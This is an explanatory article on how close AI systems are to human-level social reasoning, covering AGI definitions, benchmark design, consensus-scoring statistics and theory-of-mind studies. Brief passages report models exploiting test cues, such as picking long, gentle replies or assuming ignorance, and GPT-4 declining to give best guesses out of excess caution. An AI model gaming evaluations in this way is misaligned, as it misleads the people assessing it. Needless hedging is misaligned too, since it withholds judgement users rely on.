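# Human-level AI and social reasoning: how close machines are to human judgement about people, and what forecasts say

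## What it would mean to be as smart as any human about people

Human-level artificial intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a computer system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Many of those tasks require social reasoning, which means working out what people believe, feel, want and will do, and which action suits the situation. For example, someone at work might guess why a colleague has gone quiet, decide whether to ask about it now or later, and choose what to say. Could a machine become "practically as smart as any human" at social reasoning, and how close are machines now?

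The phrase is vaguer than it sounds, especially "any human". "Practically" can mean "almost", so that only a few people would still do better, or "in practice", so that success depends on how real dealings with people turn out, regardless of test scores.

### Three bars

"Any human" could mean an ordinary person, nearly every individual, or the few people who are best at judging people, and these standards differ greatly in difficulty.

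Matching the median adult is the lowest of the standards for human-level social reasoning. Half of all adults would still reason about people better than a system that only met this standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the step from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, uses "AGI" in roughly this sense, to mean median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

Matching nearly every individual adult is a much higher bar, and probably the closest to what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes such a system as one at the 99th percentile of a human sample on all ten of the framework's mental faculties, including social cognition. That is stricter than it looks, because hardly any person is that good at everything. A novelist may be superb at reading motives but bad at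 bargaining. A system could be worse than her at reading motives and worse than a car salesman at bargaining, and still beat each of them overall.

The best specialists are the negotiators, therapists and diplomats who have practised for decades on hard cases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a definition at this level, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", for systems that equal or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same report attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI timelines to differing definitions, so a forecast date means little without knowing which definition it uses.

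An AI system can give advice as good as a sensible adult's and still fall short of more perceptive or experienced people. Suppose a brother and sister have inherited their mother's house. He lives in it and wants to stay, but she wants to sell. The sister asks an AI system for advice, and it proposes that her brother buy out her half at a valuation both accept. This is sound advice, and about what a sensible adult would suggest. But the sister has mentioned twice that she drove over every weekend during the last three years of their mother's illness, and that her brother has never acknowledged it. A perceptive friend would gather that money is not the main issue. Enough people are this perceptive that a system that misses the point can't be said to match nearly every adult. Even if a better system noticed it, a family mediator with twenty years' experience could probably still advise the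 sister on whom to talk to first, and suggest that the brother bring up those weekends himself before anyone names a price.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools. It also objects that the comparison is sociological, while a definition should be formal. The argument is right about the phrase on its own but weaker against a percentile in a named group, which does not require people to be alike. Some of the objection still applies to social reasoning, because the correct answer can change with the group. A refusal that sounds tactful in one country sounds like a yes in another, so a system could score above the median in the first and well below it in the second.

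### What "about people" covers

The classic description of social intelligence comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 called it the ability to understand and manage people, "to act wisely in human relations". Understanding people and managing them are different abilities, and the difference matters a good deal for machines.

In 1990 the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer defined one part of this ability, emotional intelligence, as monitoring one's own and other people's feelings, telling them apart, and using that information to guide thought and action. Later researchers split over how to measure it. Some ask people to rate themselves, while others measure what is called ability emotional intelligence, using tasks with scored answers, such as naming the emotion that a described event would produce. Only the scored tasks are much use for testing machines,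 since a language model's self-rating is just more text it has generated.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The beliefs need not be true. If the sister believes that her brother has forgotten her weekends, she will act on that belief, even if he thinks of them every day and is too ashamed to say so. Anyone predicting what she will do has to distinguish what she believes from what is true.

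Everyday speech uses "empathy" for two different things. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling something in response. A con man may have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy. Tests that score answers can show cognitive empathy in people or machines, but they can't directly show whether the person or machine feels anything.

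For the purposes of testing, social reasoning comes apart into five working abilities:

- keeping track of what other people believe;
- understanding emotions and responding to them;
- judging what is appropriate and who is in the right;
- reading faces, voices and scenes;
- dealing with people in a live exchange.

The quarrel over the house calls on all five within the first ten minutes.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

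Definitions of AGI differ in how much social reasoning they include, and two of the more careful ones take opposite approaches to it.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems on two scales at once. Generality is the range of tasks that a system can handle. Performance is how well it does them compared with people, and it rises through five levels:

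| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than every human |

A system counts as "Competent AGI" if it reaches the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, and the researchers think this level best fits many earlier definitions of AGI. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at Emerging. They define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of whether it is conscious or has feelings, so a system doesn't need affective empathy to qualify.

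Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so their "Competent" label sets different standards for different social tasks. Nearly everyone has comforted a friend, so a system rated Competent at comforting matches the median adult. A system rated Competent at psychotherapy matches the median professional, since few people practise it, and this is close to the specialists' standard.

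"Levels of AGI" proposes that any future AGI benchmark include interpersonal and "intra-personal" social intelligence (the latter concerns oneself), and it lists theory of mind among the abilities to test. It also criticizes OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", partly because emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value. The paper does not provide a benchmark, but it suggests that the share of tasks a system must pass would be very high, though probably below 100%. It leaves open whether any tasks should be compulsory, so a system could be rated a Competent AGI on the scale as written even if it were very bad at dealing with people.

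*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls a system AGI once it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. It measures this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, including general knowledge, working memory and visual processing, and makes each worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 is AGI. The paper scores GPT-4, from 2023, at 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57.

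Theory of mind gets 2 of the 100 points, as part of on-the-spot reasoning. In the sample question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in the supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside have gone mouldy, and the model has to judge whether she is likely to know. GPT-4 scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 2. Among other social skills, cognitive empathy falls under common sense, recognising facial emotion under vision, and holding a fluid spoken conversation under hearing.

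A system that failed every question on theory of mind could therefore still score 98. It would not count as AGI, because the definition requires 100, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile of scores because a total can hide a crippling weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, so that a severe gap in any one lowers the overall score. On either view, a machine that cannot reason about people is not generally intelligent. But full marks for theory of mind show only that a system can do what nearly every adult does without effort. Questions like the one about mouldy crisps are too easy to distinguish a diplomat's social skill from an ordinary adult's. The examples are also specific to English and its associated cultures, as the researchers acknowledge, and this is a bigger drawback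 when testing manners than when testing algebra.

A claim about social reasoning needs a level of performance and a set of tests to measure it. The Levels scale has several levels but no tests, while the ability-by-ability definition has tests but only one level. Public claims often specify neither. In September 2026, after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Nobody can tell from such statements whether the speaker meant to include cases like the siblings and their house.

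### In practice, and over months

So far the system in the example has only given advice. Someone still has to sit at a kitchen table and talk to the sister, who is close to tears, notice within a second that a word has upset her, and change course. Burnell and colleagues treat deciding what to produce and producing it well as at least partly separate abilities. People often think of the right reply only after the conversation is over. The gap between the two abilities is presumably different for a language model. In a typed exchange, most of the task is finding the right words, and the model produces words easily. A phone call also involves timing and tone, and a conversation in person adds facial expressions.

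Judging people well also involves noticing when something needs doing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the well-educated-adult definition highly for naming its reference group precisely, but finds it unclear whether good performance on request is enough. With people it often isn't. A friend notices that the sister is hurt about the weekends without being asked. An examiner who asks a system whether she is hurt has already done part of the task by identifying what to look for.

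Morris and colleagues count a demonstrated ability as sufficient, even if the system is not in use, but they warn that performance can drop once ordinary people use it. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert on its best output but perhaps only Competent when most people used it, because few users knew how to phrase a request. The same could happen with advice, because a distressed person gives a muddled, one-sided account rather than the clear description used in a test.

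Being somebody's manager, therapist or friend for eight months takes a kind of memory that answering one stranger's question does not. It means remembering in June what she said in March, noticing that she no longer mentions her brother, keeping promises, and making amends for an offence given in April. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, finds near-unanimous agreement that an AGI should retain information and reuse it later. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage, which they test with questions such as: "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" Their results show that a system can get full marks for theory of mind and still be unable to remember whom it met the day before. Developers can work around the weakness by feeding a model a long record of past conversations each time,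 but the researchers think this fails to scale once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The scores date from 2025 and newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the zero is no guide to what current products can do.

### What a language model is

Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing. At each point in the text, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly so that the model assigns a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. A vision-language model also takes in images or video.

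Training a language model to predict text can encourage social reasoning without anyone designing it to, because so much human writing is about people, including novels, advice columns, court reports and quarrels on internet forums. If a character in a story hides a letter and her husband then goes to the desk, a system that keeps track of what the husband doesn't know can more easily predict the next sentence. Much of the dispute about machine theory of mind is over how far training produces such tracking and how far it produces something simpler that looks similar.

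A model with only this training continues text, so it may well continue a rude message rudely. In preference training, people compare alternative answers and say which they prefer, and developers adjust the model toward the preferred kind, often using a second model that has learned to imitate the ratings. Much of a chatbot's patience and politeness comes from this stage. Reinforcement learning is the broader method of letting a model make attempts, scoring the results, and strengthening whatever led to high scores. Preference training often uses it, with the ratings as the score. Developers also use it where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct, but a computer can't check in this way whether a letter of condolence helped.

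Every test score for such systems should be treated with caution. As a researcher says in the National Academies' *Just how intelligent is artificial intelligence*, they learn from the statistics of their data and will use any cue that yields the right answer, even one unrelated to what they are supposed to be learning. If the best of four replies in a social test is usually the longest and gentlest, a model can do very well by choosing long, gentle replies without using the story.

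## How a machine's social judgement is compared with people's

To compare a machine's social judgement with people's, researchers choose an ability, write questions that test it, and decide which answers count as right. They give the questions to a group of people and to the model, which usually takes the test several times. Then they work out how many of the people the model outscored. The choices at every step can change the result, and the choice of right answers probably changes it most.

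Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) based *NICE*, a test of social intelligence, on eight psychological theories and interviews with ten experts. They divided social intelligence into eleven abilities, such as communication and social perception, and wrote 137 questions set in everyday Chinese life. Each question describes a situation and offers three responses, which the test taker ranks from best to worst. An answer is right only if the whole order matches the experts' order, so blind guessing would get about one question in six right. Fourteen adults took the test, and five language models took it three times each.

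Models are given the same test several times because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer a question well once and badly the next time. Averaging the runs gives a steadier score but hides occasional failures. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will get it right ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a set of 544 prompts that measures whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. In social tasks, the failures may matter more than the average, since one cruel reply can hurt a grieving person even if the other nine are kind.

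Ten runs of one model give much less varied answers than ten people do, though. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 models ten times on each question from 258 psychology experiments and found that a model's repeated answers varied very little.

### Deciding which answer is right

Suppose a test describes a woman who wants to sell her late mother's house, and test-takers must say what she wants most from her brother. The test's designers could set the answer key in four ways.

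The researchers could have a panel of family mediators set the answer key. Agreement with the panel shows that a model judges as experienced people do, which is the usual standard in tests of workplace judgement, including teamwork. But mediators may make the same mistakes because they have similar training. Disagreement with an expert key is also hard to interpret. On NICE, educated adults matched the experts' full ranking only 70% of the time. Some of the other 30% must be error, but some may be reasonable disagreement, and the score doesn't separate the two.

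They could instead ask a thousand ordinary people and use the most common answer, or the average if the answers are ratings. This is called consensus scoring. For some questions, this is enough. Whether a remark is rude depends largely on whether people find it rude, so a model that predicts such norms has predicted a fact. Wu and colleagues point out that many everyday judgements, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no objective answer. But what the sister wants doesn't depend on what other people think, so if most of the thousand say "money", they are still only guessing.

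The correct answers on a test can also come from a psychological theory, without polling people. In a false-belief task, someone who didn't see an object being moved should look for it where she left it. A theory of emotion might hold that losing something through another person's fault produces anger. Correct answers show that a model can apply the rule, but not that the rule fits a particular person, who may be more sad than angry about such a loss.

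Finally, the researchers could find out what happened by asking the sister privately or seeing which offer she accepts. This is the only answer key that tests whether a judgement about her is true, and it is the slowest and most expensive to obtain. She may not know what she wants, or may not say. Advice is even harder to check, because once she has followed it, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers would need many similar cases and would have to assign the advice at random.

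### Why consensus scoring favours machines

Suppose people rate how hurt the sister is on a ten-point scale, and the correct answer is the average rating in the whole population. One person's rating misses that average by some error, and the errors have variance s², so a typical miss is about s. If n people rate her independently, their errors partly cancel, and for the mean of their ratings

variance = s²/n.

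With s = 1.5 points and n = 100, an ordinary person's typical error is 1.5 points, while a system that has learned only what a hundred people would say on average has a typical error of 1.5/10, or 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 8% of people will land within 0.15 of the average on any one question, but almost nobody will do so consistently over twenty questions. The system therefore beats almost everyone, even if it has no insight into the sister.

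The same thing happens with multiple choice. If 60% of people choose the most popular answer to each question, the average person scores 60%, while a system that always picks the popular answer scores 100%.

Language models predict the average person's answers less well than one might expect, given how many people's writing and ratings go into their training. Wu and colleagues measured how closely each model's average answers followed people's average answers within an experiment, using R², the squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. The best results were 0.59 for experiments in text, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video. When the researchers compared one half of the participants with the other, R² for text was 0.93. Newer and larger models did better, but they improved much more slowly here than on tests of mathematics and coding.

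These figures don't show that models are worse than individual people at guessing the average, because half a crowd's answers match the other half's far more closely than any one person's would. The experiments also cover physical objects and probability, not just people, and their finely graded answers are harder to match than a single most popular answer. Real models are still some way behind the ideal average-predictor in the calculation, but a model could be much less accurate than that ideal and still beat most people on a test scored by consensus.

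Now suppose there is an outside truth. The sister has said privately how hurt she is, and the errors are distances from her answer. People's errors are no longer independent, because everyone has read the same one-sided account and holds many of the same assumptions. Let the errors of any two raters correlate at r. The variance of the sum of n ratings contains n terms of size s², one for each rater, and n(n−1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

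variance = s²(1/n + r(n−1)/n).

When the errors of the same hundred raters correlate at r = 0.2, the typical error of their average is about 0.68 points, rather than the 0.15 it would be if their errors were independent. Ten thousand raters would only reduce it to 0.67, because averaging does not remove errors that raters share. The hundred raters' average is about as accurate as the average of five independent raters.

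A typical miss of 0.68 is still much smaller than 1.5, so predicting the crowd's answer would beat most individuals even when scored against the truth. An unusually perceptive friend could do better, but consensus scoring would penalise her. If she knew exactly how hurt the sister was, her answer would typically be marked 0.68 points wrong, while the system that copied the crowd would get a nearly perfect score. High marks on a consensus key can therefore show that a model knows what people generally think, but not that it understands someone better than people generally do.

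### Choosing the people

The human baseline matters nearly as much as the key. Burnell and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind framework sets the 99th-percentile standard, rate a system by the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms. The sample has to be large to reveal much about the top of the range. A group of 14 has only about a 13% chance of including anyone from the top 1% of the population, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

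Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They want adults because real tasks draw on knowledge and skills that people develop by adulthood, often through schooling. Students and online volunteers are easier to recruit, but they don't represent adults in general, because students tend to be young and volunteers tend to like filling in questionnaires.

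A less visible problem is that some human participants don't try. On a test with four options per question, attentive people might score 80%. If one participant in five clicks at random to collect the fee, the human average drops to 69%. A model that scores 75% then appears better than people, although it does worse than the average participant who tried. Attention checks and paying for accuracy both help.

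The people and the model should also get the same test, which is hard to arrange when an experiment designed for a screen with sliders and pictures has to become a prompt. In CogGym, a single file specifies each experiment, and software turns it into both a web page for people and a prompt for models. Burnell and colleagues add that people should have the same tools as the model. If the model can search the internet during a test, the people should be able to search it too.

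### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, and eight of them are basic building blocks:

- perception;
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and self-restraint.

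The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several building blocks. To console the sister on the phone, for example, a system would have to hear that her voice has changed, remember what she said about the weekends, and hold back its opinion of her brother.

The framework splits social cognition into social perception (reading faces, tone of voice and body language), theory of mind (including reasoning about emotions), and social skills. Social skills involve understanding norms and acting on them. They include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, though Burnell and colleagues note that one could consider the last two harmful. The framework has no separate entries for comforting someone or judging who is in the right.

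The protocol has three stages. Researchers first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them, and an independent third party should check them. They should also vary in format and in difficulty for people. Researchers then give the same tasks to the human sample. Finally, they draw up a profile showing where the system falls among people on each faculty, with a margin of uncertainty. By this standard, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a serious weakness, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle in at least some real situations.

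The profile leaves out several things that matter in dealing with people. It does not include speed, though a five-second silence on the phone can sound like disapproval. It covers what a system can do but not what it tends to do, and a model that can work out that a sister is being unfair to her brother might still take her side. Burnell and colleagues also do not treat creativity as a separate faculty. They insist that anyone deploying a system should test it on the actual job, and they say empirical work still has to show how each faculty relates to performance in real use.

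So far the framework has produced more tests than results. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues list social cognition among the areas with the fewest good tests. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five faculties, including social cognition.

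In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes their entry, which won a prize for executive functions. It consists of simple games about building farms and fighting battles, with rules that change halfway through. Five people found the battle games trivial, while some leading models had trouble with them. The framework calls for tasks of this kind, but five people are not a representative sample of adults. Nobody seems to have published a profile of a real system across all ten faculties yet, so nobody can say at what percentile any current model stands on social cognition as the framework defines it.

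### A profile from NICE

NICE does have a profile of real models, on a smaller scale. The five models, all from spring 2026, averaged 75.1%, against 70.4% for the people. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 78.8%, just ahead of GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 came last with 71%. The averages for the eleven abilities are more informative:

| Ability | Models | People | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
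| Social responsibility | 90.0% | 72.6% | models ahead |
| Self-consistency | 72.2% | 58.3% | models ahead |
| Emotional utilization | 95.6% | 82.7% | models ahead |
| Social perception | 78.9% | 66.7% | models ahead |
| Adaptive learning | 78.9% | 68.5% | models ahead |
| Observational imitation | 63.9% | 60.7% | no |
| Relationship management | 85.1% | 84.6% | no |
| Social understanding | 80.6% | 81.5% | no |
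| Moral and ethical intelligence | 71.7% | 73.2% | no |
| Sociocultural intelligence | 67.2% | 71.4% | no |
| Communication | 42.8% | 51.8% | people ahead |

Emotional utilization means reasoning from emotional information, such as working out why someone is upset and what to do about it. Self-consistency means keeping a stable role and personality during a conversation. Social understanding, on which models and people perform equally well, covers the needs and thoughts that others leave unspoken. Of the eleven categories, it is the closest to theory of mind.

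The overall lead is about six questions out of 137. Qi and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but their test treats fifteen runs of only five models as fifteen separate test takers. The human data are weaker still. If all fourteen people had the same ability, with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points, more than the 3.2 actually observed. NICE therefore hardly distinguishes these people from one another, so a model's percentile among them would mean very little.

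Communication was the weakest ability for people and for every model, and the only one where people were clearly ahead. NICE has twelve questions on communication, so the nine-point gap is about one question. With eleven comparisons, a gap this close to the margin of error will appear fairly often by chance. Qi and colleagues also compare the models with the three best people on each ability, which widens the communication gap to 24 points. But they chose those people after seeing the scores, and on twelve questions the top three of fourteen will include some who were lucky.

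Qi and colleagues note that a model tended to fail the same communication questions in all three runs, and they take this as evidence of a systematic weakness. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they set the models to choose the most likely word at each step, which removes most of the randomness between runs.

One example is more persuasive than the averages. A question about meeting someone for the first time includes the option of bowing at 180 degrees. The models and the people all chose the same sensible response as the best. Ten of the fourteen people ranked the bow last, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second every time. GPT-5.5's explanation was that the bow was a sign of politeness. A test that asked only for the best response would not have revealed this mistake. The ranking suggests that some models may treat more deference as better manners, even past the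 point where a person would look ridiculous.

NICE uses only written scenes and Chinese social norms, as its makers acknowledge, so the profile may not hold elsewhere.

### What a high score means in a machine

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists establish this by studying people, and the results may not carry over to machines. In people, for example, a large vocabulary is a fairly good sign of general intelligence, partly because quick learners pick up more words from the same books and conversations. A language model has been trained on text containing nearly every word, so its vocabulary is a much weaker sign of its other abilities. Similarly, someone who can explain why a remark hurt can usually tell when to stop talking, since both skills come from years of living among people, but a model might well have one skill without the other.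 zxsimon points out that decades of research connect people's test scores with how they do at work, while very little such research exists for language models.

Familiarity with the questions can also inflate a machine's score. Psychologists have published many social tests, with answers and long discussions, and a model's training data may include all of this. Keeping questions private avoids the problem, and changing the details of a well-known story, as researchers have done with false-belief tasks, helps reveal it. Writing a new test from old materials gives only partial protection. For NICE, Qi and colleagues adapted all twelve questions on emotional utilization, the models' best ability, from existing tests and experiments. But they wrote nine of the twelve questions on adaptive learning from scratch, and the models had a similar lead there, so familiarity probably doesn't fully explain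 it.

A score can also understate a model's ability, because answers depend on the wording of the prompt and a single wording may not produce the model's best ones. zxsimon suggests testing many prompts and reporting the range of scores. For social judgement, the low end of that range matters as much as the high end.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She recommends borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't assume that a correct response has the same cause as it would in an adult human.

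A reasonable reply is that performance is what matters. Burnell and colleagues define their ten faculties by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. People rely on family mediators without knowing how their brains work. If a model handled thousands of unfamiliar quarrels as well as a sensible adult, finding that it used a strange method wouldn't make its advice any worse.

This defence works well when the test closely resembles the job, but less well when a written test with three options is used as evidence about months of live conversation. The doubts about familiar questions and construct validity are also doubts about whether performance will hold up in untested conditions. Mitchell's cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was using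 his questioners' tiny movements to decide when to stop, so he was reliable only when he could see someone who already knew the answer.

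## Keeping track of what other people believe

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have one. The ability is hard to test for when the beliefs are true. If Anna knows where her key is, an observer who understands nothing about minds can predict where she will look just from knowing where the key is. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner avoided this problem by telling children stories about characters with false beliefs. Their false-belief task became the standard test for children and, forty years later, for language models.

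### Who saw the key move

Anna puts her house key under a flowerpot while Ben watches, then leaves for work. Ben moves the key to the shed. Carla, a neighbour who has only just come to her window, sees him do it.

| Character | Saw | Believes the key is | Needing the key, will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | the key go under the flowerpot | under the flowerpot | lift the flowerpot |
| Ben | both moves | in the shed | go to the shed |
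| Carla | the key go into the shed | in the shed | go to the shed |

The reader knows the key is in the shed and has to set that knowledge aside to answer for Anna. Most children can do this by age four or five.

Now suppose Anna looks back over the hedge and sees Ben carrying the key to the shed, but he doesn't notice her. She knows where the key is, but Ben thinks she thinks it is under the flowerpot. Ben has a false second-order belief, which is a belief about a belief. He will be surprised when she walks straight to the shed. If Carla saw Anna look back, she knows that Ben is wrong about what Anna thinks, which is a third-order belief.

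The bookkeeping grows quickly. Among n people, the number of chains of the form "Carla thinks that Ben thinks that Anna thinks", with k people in the chain, is

n(n−1)^(k−1),

because anyone except the person just named can come next. Three people give 3 first-order beliefs to keep track of, 6 second-order and 12 third-order. Five people give 5, 20 and 80, and every event in the story may change any of them.

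Readers seldom need all of this, since people who watched something together usually agree about it and know that they agree. In most test stories, Ben thinks Anna thinks the key is wherever it went in the last move they both saw. This rule fails when Anna looks back over the hedge, because both of them saw the key go to the shed but Ben doesn't know that Anna saw it. A machine that followed the rule could pass many tests and still get the hedge story wrong.

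### A claim of success and a transparent bag

The dispute about language models began in February 2023 with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, a paper by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University. In a version from that March (Kosinski, 2023), he reported testing several models on 40 false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first GPT-3 solved about 40%, which he compared with the performance of children aged three and a half. A January 2022 version of the model solved 70%, which he compared with that of six-year-olds.

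Some of the stories were like the one about Anna's key. In others, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate.

Within weeks, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) reported the opposite result after small changes to such stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so anyone looking at it would see popcorn whatever the label said, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the character still believed the label. It seemed to be giving the usual answer for that kind of story. Ullman argued that researchers should start out sceptical of such abilities and give striking failures more weight than a high average score.

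*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the final version of Kosinski's paper, used a much stricter test. Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character knows the truth, and a copy of each with the places or labels swapped. In a matched story, for example, the character might look inside the bag. A model that always answers with the label would get the false-belief story right but this matched story wrong. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model gave 16 correct answers. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories by hand, so that models couldn't have memorised them.

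Under these rules, a GPT-3 model from November 2022, newer than the one that had scored 70%, solved only 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%. All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the gap between them. If mistakes were independent, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would solve about 19% of the tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve about 72%. Real mistakes cluster in particular stories, so this is only a rough guide, but GPT-4 may have improved less per question than the rise from 20% to 75% suggests.

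The paper again compared the best model with six-year-olds. The review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) explains that the figures for children came from past studies, so no child took these 40 tasks under these rules. Dolan (2025), in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, reports that GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks about mislabelled containers but only 60% of those about moved objects.

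Ullman's alterations are less trivial than their name suggests. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about seeing and still be able to reason from what a character knows.

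*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that GPT models did badly on altered stories, but the 757 people tested on them also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman's rule that failures should outweigh successes is reasonable if the altered stories are easy for anyone who has a theory of mind. If adults fail them too, a machine's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one.

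### Five tests, with people for comparison

The altered stories were a side study to the main experiment, in which Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to 250 people and three models, running each model 15 times per test. Four of the tests were already public, so they wrote new items for those in case the models had been trained on the old ones. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, faux pas, hints (such as "It's a bit hot in here" from someone who wants the window open), and "strange stories" about behaviour such as misdirection.

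| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | level with people | level | level |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hints | better | level | worse |
| Strange stories | better | level | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | much worse | better |

Nearly all the people and models answered the false-belief questions correctly, so the questions were too easy to rank them. Surprisingly, the best model on the faux pas test was the one that did worst on every other test that separated the models. It got a perfect score in all but one run, while GPT-4 scored lower than people.

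In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought curtains and put them up. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Test-takers are asked whether somebody said something they shouldn't have, and then whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, which is the question that counts. The correct answer is no. GPT-4 could explain why Jill would be hurt, but answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of the 349 answers from the two GPT models said that the speaker did know.

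Strachan and colleagues then asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered every item correctly. It had been able to work out the most likely explanation before, but hadn't given it as an answer.

The speaker in these stories never knows, so a model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would still get full marks without using the story. To test for this, the researchers wrote six new stories, each in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that she did, or gave no sign either way. They tested the models and 900 more people on these. GPT-4's answers shifted with the evidence, as people's did. LLaMA2's answers were much the same when the speaker seemed to know as when there was no sign either way, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its perfect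 score had probably come from a tendency to assume ignorance.

GPT-4 remained much more hesitant than people. When a story gave no sign either way, it declined to choose in 42 of 90 answers, while people declined in 28 of 303. Strachan and colleagues suggest that training meant to stop models from inventing facts may have made GPT-4 this cautious. GPT-4 was right that the story doesn't say what Lisa knew, but Jill needs a best guess about that to decide whether to be angry.

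### Beliefs inside beliefs

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains of mental states in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, on subjects such as infidelity and competition at work. Each story came with true-or-false statements involving two to six mental states. They count the reasoner's own thought, so "I think you believe" is second order here but first order in the numbering used for the story of the key.

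| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

GPT-4 did as well as people overall, and Flan-PaLM, a Google model, did slightly worse. Smaller models did badly. LaMDA, for instance, answered "true" to everything and so scored exactly 50%.

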